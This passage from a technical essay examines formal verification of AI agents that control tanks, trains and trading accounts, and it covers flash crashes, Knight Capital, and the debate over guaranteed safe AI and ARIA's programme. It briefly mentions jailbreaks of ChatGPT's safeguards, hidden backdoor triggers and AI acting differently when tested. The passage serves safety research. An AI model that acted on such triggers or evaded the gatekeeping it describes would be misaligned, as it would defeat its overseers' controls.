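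Simple dynamics helped more, particularly where one extreme case covered all the others. For ACAS X, that case was the slowest permitted climb, and for the train it was one last cycle of full acceleration. A polynomial that overestimates stopping distance was enough to verify the freight train, even though its brakes are complicated and the slopes are unknown.

The fallback contributed most, because verification only has to show that the fallback is available now, not predict everything the controller will do. A train is safe now if it can still stop, whatever the controller does later. Aircraft can't stop in the air, and if two are already too close, no advisory can separate them. This is why there are billions of states in which no advisory passes.

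A general-purpose agent with a command line, a web browser and an email account lacks all three features. The command line can run any program, so nobody can list every command the agent might issue. No equation describes what happens after the agent emails a stranger, and no single default action is safe for every task the agent might be doing.

For a particular plant, designers can restore much of this by narrowing the interface:

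- They can replace the command line with a short list of calls whose arguments have fixed limits.
- They can admit only calls whose effect on the plant has known bounds, and make sure that the agent's other tools have no route to the plant.
- They can give each of several agents its own share of a common resource, such as water or electrical power, just as the radio centre gives each train its own track. Each agent then needs only its own proof.
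- They can put a small, readable program between the language model and the plant, treat the model's proposals as one more input, and check that program's decisions for every combination of inputs, as Dennis and colleagues did.

If the plant has no fallback, the interface can't supply one. The designers have to add equipment, such as an overflow pipe for the tank, or set the limits early enough that the agent can never bring the plant into a state it can't recover from.

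## Agents that act on markets

A trading agent also sends separate commands to something that keeps changing between them. Its account and the market fit the definition of a hybrid automaton quite well:

| Part of the automaton | In a trading account |
|---|---|
| Variables | Cash, debt, shares held, unfilled orders, the market price |
| Flows | Interest builds up on the debt, and the price moves |
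| Jumps | The agent places or cancels an order, or the exchange fills one |
| Resets | A fill instantly changes the cash and the number of shares |
| Guards | The broker sells the shares when the account reaches its margin limit |
| Modes | Normal trading, a halt, a closed market |

The margin limit protects a broker who has lent the agent money. The account's equity, its value minus its debt, must stay above a certain percentage of the account's value. Otherwise the broker sells the shares, which traders call liquidation. During a halt, no trades take place and the price doesn't change, but interest still accrues and traders may still be able to enter and cancel orders.

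### How a price differs from a water level

The proofs about the tank relied on its water rising by at most 3 cm per second. No physical law limits how fast a price can move. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate about the market crash of 6 May 2010, described a fall of 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. A price can also jump from one value to another without passing through those in between, for example when bad news arrives overnight. If the model allows any price movement, the price can reach any value immediately, so no claim that depends on it can be proved.

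Other traders also react to the agent and to one another, sometimes all in the same way. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied thousands of real-money accounts managed by one language model. In one hour, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token. A market model that treats traders as independent would give such an hour a probability near zero.

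The fallback is also less reliable in a market. Closing the tank's valve always stops the inflow, but an agent can sell its shares only if someone buys them.

### Asking for a probability instead

Without a worst case to rely on, one can ask how likely a run is to ever reach an unsafe state. A stochastic hybrid system makes this possible by replacing the automaton's open choices with probabilities. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (Bouyer, Brihaye and colleagues, 2020) defines a version in which chance determines how long the system stays in a mode, which jump follows and what values the jump gives the variables. Between jumps, the variables follow a fixed law. Other versions make the movement between jumps random, which suits prices better.

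Bouyer and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable even for systems with constant rates and simple guards. The systems in their proof simulate two-counter machines and reach the target with probability either 0 or 1. An estimate with an error of at most 0.49 would distinguish the two cases, so no algorithm can compute even such a crude estimate for every system.

Approximation can work if the system is decisive, meaning that, with probability 1, a run eventually reaches either an unsafe state or a state from which the probability of an accident is zero. A program can calculate the probability of reaching each kind of state within n steps. The probability of reaching an unsafe state is a lower bound on the risk, and 1 minus the probability of reaching the other kind is an upper bound. Because the system is decisive, the two bounds converge as n grows.

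Take an agent that starts with one unit of money and gains a unit with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4 in each trade. It is ruined if it reaches zero. The true probability of ruin is 2/3, but this system isn't decisive. Ruin remains possible however rich the agent becomes, so the upper bound stays at 1 forever. Now suppose the agent must stop trading for good when it has three units:

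| Trades | Probability of ruin so far | Probability of having stopped safely | Bounds on eventual ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.400–0.640 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 0.446 | 0.496–0.554 |
| 6 | 0.519 | 0.467 | 0.519–0.533 |

The bounds converge to 10/19, or about 0.526. The stopping rule reduces the risk and makes it possible to calculate the risk by this method.

Bouyer and colleagues also proved that a system is decisive if every cycle of jumps includes one that redraws all the continuous quantities at random, regardless of their old values. If the flows and probabilities also meet certain conditions, an algorithm can approximate the risk. A trading account doesn't meet the reset condition, because its debt and holdings, like the tank's water level, carry over from one jump to the next.

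A limit on the number of jumps makes the problem easier. *SReach* (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2014) draws values for all the random quantities, checks the resulting automaton with dReach, and repeats this until a statistical test shows that the estimate is accurate enough. One example took 658 samples and 55 minutes. The method requires the probability distribution of every random quantity. An engineer can measure a sensor's noise thousands of times, but market crashes are rare, and traders change their behaviour after each one. The calculated risk of a crash is therefore only as reliable as the assumed distribution.

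### A cascade of forced sales

Liquidation can spread from one account to another. Suppose four agents each hold 1,000 shares of the same company, which they bought partly with borrowed money. The broker sells all of an agent's shares when the agent's equity is 20% of the shares' value or less. Each forced sale lowers the share price by $2. Bad news then lowers the price from $100 to $97.

| Agent | Debt per share ($) | Broker sells at or below ($) | What happens |
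|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.60 | 97 | The sale lowers the price from 97 to 95 |
| B | 76.00 | 95 | The sale lowers the price from 95 to 93 |
| C | 74.40 | 93 | The sale lowers the price from 93 to 91 |
| D | 70.40 | 88 | No sale, because the price is still 91 |

The forced sales turn a $3 fall into a $9 fall. The cascade ends because the price stays above agent D's limit. Even if it didn't, there could be at most four forced sales, since each agent can lose its shares only once. This proof works for any price movement, as long as the agents buy no more shares.

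A different rule can produce a Zeno execution. Suppose that after each fall in the price, the broker sells just enough shares to cause another fall half as large. A $4 fall then leads to further falls of $2, $1, 50 cents and so on, for a total of $8 including the first. If shares were infinitely divisible and each sale took half as long as the one before, infinitely many sales would fit into a finite time.

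Real brokers sell whole shares. If selling 1,000 shares still lowers the price by $2, the broker sells 1,000, 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and finally 1 share, rounding down each time. The cascade ends after ten sales.

A short cascade can still be disastrous. If each fall in price caused a larger one, the sales would end when the accounts ran out of shares, but the price might have collapsed by then. The number of shares limits the number of sales, but the depth of the fall depends on how other traders respond, and the $2 in this example is an assumption about that response.

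### A fee with no first moment

Financial rules can also fail in continuous time without any Zeno execution. Vašíček and colleagues modelled a bank account that starts with 10,000. The owner withdraws 8,000 at time 10 and 1,500 at time 20, leaving 500. The bank charges a single fee of 10 as soon as the balance is below 1,000.

In the model, a withdrawal changes the balance at every moment after the withdrawal, but not at the moment it happens. The fee is therefore due at the first moment after time 20. No such moment exists, because for any time after 20 there is an earlier one that is also after 20, as 20.25 is for 20.5. The reasoning program kept searching for an earlier moment and never finished, so it couldn't report even the balance at time 5, before any fee was due.

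The researchers found two ways to repair the model. The bank can charge the fee after a small fixed delay, or charge it at the same instant as the withdrawal so that the balance goes straight from 2,000 to 490.

A margin rule that requires a sale as soon as the price is below $97 has no solution in continuous time, because when a price falls smoothly through $97, there is no first moment when it is below $97. There is a first moment when it is $97 or less, so a rule that says "at or below $97" works.

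### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume is a poor measure of demand. If other traders passed 10,000 contracts back and forth in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next, even if nobody wanted to keep them.

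*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes the findings of investigators at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator. Outstanding buy orders for the E-Mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000. With no limit based on price or time, a trading program sold contracts faster than buyers could absorb them.

The exchange's automatic halt worked where the program's own rule had failed. At 2:45:28 p.m., it paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices then steadied and recovered, although the program kept selling until 2:51.

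Individual shares had no such common pause. Berman explained that many firms paused their own trading at different times, so buyers disappeared unpredictably. Procter & Gamble's loss for the day grew from 23% to 36% within about a minute, and some other shares traded for a penny. The SEC later approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

A halt must also last long enough for traders to use it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short after major news. Five seconds would also be too short for many language models. The heater agent's fastest decision, for example, took 10.6 seconds.

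### Knight Capital's missing counter

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to one of eight servers, where a technician had not installed new code. The old code on that server had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter years earlier and never retested the code.

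Knight's trading program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The program lacked a simple check to stop trading once the number of shares traded equaled the number ordered. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the program.

Other guards existed but didn't stop the orders. A price limit didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block new orders. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight relied on people watching a screen, which showed delayed and inaccurate figures at busy times.

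Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

### Language models as traders

Live tests of recent trading agents show why such guards belong outside the model. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested agents in several markets and found that most earned poor returns and managed risk badly. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that the software around the language model influenced results more than the choice of model did.

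Barton and colleagues, who run the platforms they studied, reached a similar conclusion from a second group of agents, which traded mostly with simulated money at real prices. In both calm and volatile markets, the agents typically used leverage of five, meaning each dollar of their own supported a $5 position. At that leverage, a 20% fall in price wipes out the agent's own money. A fall of that size is about 65 times the typical hourly price movement in the calmest sixth of cases, but only 11 times in the most volatile sixth. The share of positions liquidated was 0.7% in the calmest cases and 4.3% in the most volatile.

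The agents had instructions to calculate how far they were from liquidation before each trade. They did so in 45% of cases, but took positions of the same size as when they didn't. A mechanical rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, though the agents would still have lost money. This estimate assumes that every sale happens at the current market price, which is optimistic in a crash.

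The rule also has to take effect together with the trade. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions were unprotected because a separate request to protect them had failed. In a hybrid automaton, opening a position and protecting it should be a single jump.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested order checks on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in a simulated market. When Sonnet's task was to offer to buy and sell at the same time, it accidentally traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Adding a one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. A check that rejected any order that would match one of the agent's own reduced it to zero, which the check guarantees by design. The full set of checks also reduced Sonnet's legitimate trading by about 15%.

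### Limits that hold at any price

Suppose an agent may hold at most 1,000 shares. It holds 900 and places five buy orders for 100 shares each. If the interface adds each new order only to the current holding when it checks the limit, it accepts all five before any of them fills, and the agent can end up with 1,400 shares. The SEC found a gap of this kind at Knight, where position limits did not count outstanding orders.

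A better rule counts everything that could still be filled. With q for the shares held and b for the shares in unfilled buy orders, the interface accepts a new order for n shares only if

q + b + n ≤ 1,000.

The condition q + b ≤ 1,000 is then an inductive invariant. The check ensures that a new order preserves it. A fill moves shares from b to q and leaves the sum unchanged, while a sale or a cancellation lowers the sum. Price movements affect neither number. The proof therefore requires no assumptions about prices, other traders or the language model. It does assume that the interface keeps counting an order until the exchange confirms its cancellation, since the exchange might fill the order first.

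Some limits on an agent's orders are not invariants, because other traders can cause the agent to exceed them. One check in TradeGauntlet limits an agent's unfilled orders to twice the amount that other traders are offering at the best prices. If they offer 50 lots, the agent may have up to 100 outstanding. If it has 100 and they withdraw 25, its orders are four times theirs. Nandi and colleagues apply this check only when an order arrives, so the ratio can exceed two afterward.

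| Claim | What a proof requires |
|---|---|
| The agent never holds more than 1,000 shares | The rule for accepting orders |
| A broker never buys more than its customer ordered | A count of filled and outstanding shares |
| An agent that pays in full loses at most what it paid | Share prices can't be negative |
| Automatic selling limits each loss to 2% | The price never jumps past the limit |
| Forced sales lower the price by at most $6 | A bound on how other traders respond |
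| The risk of liquidation this month is below 1% | The true probabilities of price movements |

An interface can enforce the first two claims, and the third depends only on a fact about shares. The other three depend on how the market behaves. For example, if a price jumps from $100 to $90, an automatic sale set to trigger at $98 takes place at $90 or less.

An engineer can guarantee a maximum loss by giving the agent a fixed budget and allowing it to buy only shares that it pays for in full. This guarantee fails if the agent borrows money. If it buys $100,000 of shares with $20,000 of its own money and $80,000 of debt, and the shares suddenly fall by 30%, it still owes $10,000 after selling everything. Selling borrowed shares is even riskier, because the agent has to buy them back later and their price can rise without limit.

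## What a proof assumes about the agent and the plant

A limit of 1,000 shares holds at any market price, but only if the agent can't also trade through a second broker. Every safety proof depends on conditions of this kind. For a physical plant, the step from "the model is safe" to "the deployed system is safe" requires four:

1. The plant stays within the modelled dynamics.
2. The sensors are accurate to within their stated errors.
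3. Commands reach the plant only through the modelled interface.
4. The safety property covers what people mean by "safe".

If one of these fails, the proof is still a correct theorem about the model, but it no longer applies to the plant.

### How each condition can fail

The quick tank's interface prevents an overflow by closing the valve at readings of 85 cm or above, which is enough if the water rises at no more than 3 cm/s. Suppose a technician fits a larger pump that raises the water at 4 cm/s. If the valve is open at a reading just under 85 cm, the level can rise for another five seconds and reach almost 105 cm. A runtime check that compares readings with the model would catch the faster rise in time only if the water had already risen too quickly at a lower level.

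Some plants also change in response to the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers who get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A safety record from before that change may no longer be a good guide to how safe the cars are.

A gauge can fail in a way that no error margin covers. If the tank's float sticks at 60 cm, the interface permits any call, and an open valve can cause an overflow within 14 seconds. A second gauge helps if the two fail independently. If each fails on one day in 1,000, both fail on the same day once in a million days. But if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as sludge or a power cut, both fail on about one day in 10,000.

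The third condition fails if the agent finds the valve's maintenance page through a web browser, or if someone opens a bypass by hand. It can also fail in hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

The fourth condition can fail even when the equipment works correctly. Suppose the tank's outlet pump sucks in air when the water level is below 22 cm, but the engineers wrote 20 cm into the safety property. An agent that seldom approaches the limit would rarely expose the mistake, but one instructed to store as little water as possible could repeatedly take the level below 22 cm. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The safety property has to be more accurate for an agent that is better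 at optimizing.

Language models can make such mistakes when they write the formal description. In an example from *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o modelled a car's locks in a way that allowed the key to be locked inside. A model checker found a sequence of events that led to this, and GPT-4o corrected its model. The error was caught only because a locked-in key was one of the things being checked for. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.

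### What measurements can establish

The exact form of the first condition is called reachset conformance. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every time step and for every starting state and series of commands, its reachable set contains the real plant's. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this is necessary and sufficient for safety to carry over from the model to the plant. But nobody can compute the reachable set of a real plant, so engineers can check conformance only on a finite number of measurements.

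*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a model from such measurements. The modeler starts with an ordinary model that predicts a single course of events, adds unknown disturbances, and looks for the smallest limits on these disturbances that let the model reproduce every measurement. If an ordinary model of the tank predicts a rise of 2 cm/s, and the measured rates run from 1.2 to 2.7 cm/s, the new model allows any rate in that range.

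The next measurement may still fall outside the interval. If all the measurements come from the same random process, the probability of this is at most 2/(n + 1) after n measurements, or 1% after 199. At 21,600 readings a day, a 1% chance could mean 216 readings outside the interval each day. Most would be harmless, because an overflow also requires a high level in the tank. Still, a physical limit, such as the capacity of the supply pipe, supports the model better than measurements alone.

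After a design change, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues immediately widen the limits, then recalibrate them with new data. They tested the method on a car's brake system, including a hydraulic unit whose inner workings they treated as unknown. They also proved that conformant models of separate components combine into a conformant model of the whole, so for five components with three versions each, engineers need 15 analyses instead of 243.

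How closely a model must match the plant depends on the property being proved. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare reachset conformance with two stricter relations. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each whole series of outputs, and simulation conformance requires it to reproduce the internal states too. Suppose a model of a tank allows a level of either 59 or 61 cm after one second, and the same level again after two. The real tank goes from 59 to 61 or from 61 to 59. The reachable sets agree at both times, so the model is enough to prove that the level never exceeds 61 cm at those times. But a proof using this model could also conclude that the level is the same at both times, which is false for the real tank.

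Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for including model error in a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 97.9% for a day but only 0.04% for a year. If ε is one in a billion, it is 99.2% for a year. A low figure means that the proof offers little assurance, though an accident may still be unlikely because most model errors do no harm.

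### Three ways to model the agent

A proof also needs a description of the agent. The most cautious description, already used for the tank's interface, lets the agent make any permitted call, so the result holds whatever model, prompt or attacker produces the calls. But this description ignores the agent's skill, and a monitor that has to allow for many errors can leave even a good agent no choice of action. The proof also can't show that the agent gets anything done, because the agent is permitted to do nothing.

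Du and Chan instead treat the agent as a correct supervisor plus an error:

θ = θ* + δ, where P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε).

Here θ is the setting the agent sends, θ* is the ideal setting, δ is the error, and β(ε) is an upper bound on the probability of an error larger than ε. Suppose an agent sets a heater's target temperature and misses the ideal by more than 5 °C in at most 1% of calls. If the fast controller changes the power by at most 0.02 watts per degree, the error changes the power by at most 0.1 watts in at least 99% of calls. The last step requires a controller with input-to-state stability, meaning that small disturbances cause only small deviations. The temperature then stays near its target, within a range that depends on the size of the errors and the time between calls.

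Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each application has to supply its own controller, error limit and call times. The approach doesn't provide certainty. At one call every 34 seconds, 1% of calls is about 25 a day, and nothing limits how bad those are. The approach also requires that small errors have small effects, which isn't true of a valve that is either open or closed. Measuring the error requires knowing the ideal setting.

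A third method checks the agent's actual choices. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state of a task in a prompt, ask the language model for an action, and add the states that could follow, repeating this until no new states appear. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability of an event such as a taxi running out of fuel. They tested openly available language models on small grid worlds and a simplified stock market, and the models generally did worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning.

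The method requires identical outputs for identical prompts, which Gross and colleagues arranged by fixing the random seeds. It also requires finitely many states, an agent without memory, and a known probability for each outcome of an action. The tank's model gives only limits on its rates, so someone would have to supply the probabilities. With readings in whole centimetres and two valve positions, the tank has 162 prompts, which the heater agent could answer in about an hour and a half. But the answers would form a table that could run the valve without the language model or its latency. If each prompt also included the nine previous readings and valve positions, there could be up to 10²² prompts.

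| Model of the agent | What it can establish | If an attacker can add text to the prompt | If the language model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any permitted call | Safety in every run | Still holds | Still holds |
| Ideal supervisor plus error | Probable closeness to the target | No longer holds | Needs new tests |
| Every choice enumerated | Exact probabilities for this agent | No longer holds | Needs a new enumeration |

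An error rate measured in testing doesn't hold under attack because it applies only to inputs like those tested. If 10,000 test calls contain no dangerous error, the error rate for similar inputs is probably below 3 in 10,000, but an attacker who finds one text that causes the error can send it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A model can also contain a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find.

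An update to the model has a similar effect, since the old tests were run on a different agent. Showing with 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur less than once in a million calls takes about three million calls without a dangerous error. At 34 seconds each, running them one after another would take more than three years. It therefore makes sense to prove safety for any permitted call, and to use the other two methods to estimate how well the agent does its job.

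### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound that others can check. For the tank, these would be the hybrid automaton, the limits of 20 and 100 cm, and a prover such as KeYmaera X. They propose applying the approach to much more than valves and trains, including household robots, medical diagnosis, DNA synthesis and stabilizing the climate.

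They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, especially if an AI might behave differently when it detects a test. They compare this to the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate world models. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers verified that bugs wouldn't cause the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or the effects of a failed transistor. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

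The same essay argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. An exact prediction would also require measuring the body's initial state, and mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

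Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything exactly, because it can include uncertainty and represent people by the set of things they might do. This works for the tank, whose model only puts bounds on the flow of water. But a set of possibilities is useful only if it excludes accidents, which is hardly possible for an agent that emails strangers.

They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a verifier needs a model that covers every way things could go wrong, which is more than a planner needs to get one plan right.

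Their broadest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of a widely used software-testing library objects that this hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, so the speaker would rather examine the threats directly. For a tank, the explicit model is useful because it showed that no single threshold is safe if the agent is too slow, which a list of threats might easily omit.

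Part of the dispute arises because the two sides are discussing proposals of different scope. The essay criticizes the idea of a DNA screening machine that would have to predict whether any sequence could harm people. One reader objects in a comment that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something narrower, a synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Both are right about the paper, because it lists the synthesizer as an easy early goal and also proposes an agent that limits the risk of harm from any given sequence.

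Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He added that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena. Another commenter answered that engineers use separate approximations for each field and build in large margins for effects they can't derive from basic physics. A third pointed out that you can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. Omohundro then said he was focused on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI.

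For narrow plants, the two sides are closer than their language suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues promise safety relative to a world model, and the critical essay accepts proofs about approximations. They still disagree about how much a proof is worth when hardware can fail and the model might be wrong, but engineers can partly resolve that with measurements, margins and backup equipment. The dispute over whether anyone can bound a plant's behaviour or define "safe" is mainly about open environments, where an agent's actions affect bodies, minds or strangers' computers. A self-driving car is in between, because engineers can model the car well but not the people around it.

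Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims more generally that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental as well as practical limits. One argument is that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. That doesn't rule out verifying a particular plant, since existing tools handle medium-sized reachability problems for timed automata, which are at least as hard in the worst case.

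Some researchers hope to learn the models that nobody can write by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites evidence that agents can learn world models with a measurable abstraction error. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors in observation, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but describes sound models of physical laws as still "challenging to construct".

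### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple led the largest attempt to put the proposal into practice, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to develop specialized AI systems and mathematical tools, then demonstrate them on physical applications with quantitative safety guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let powerful AI act only through verified channels.

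In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write models and proofs.

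ARIA later dropped its planned second funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Existing physical projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their planned end. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

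Dalrymple also preferred information technology because results come faster there. None of these reasons is evidence that engineers can't model physical plants, but the programme will now do less to settle the dispute about physical models. It now concentrates on software, where even the speaker of *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified programs, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

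Ammann lists industrial process control and water treatment among the possible later applications. One design combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, which are certified together. She expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so the programme also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missed cases.
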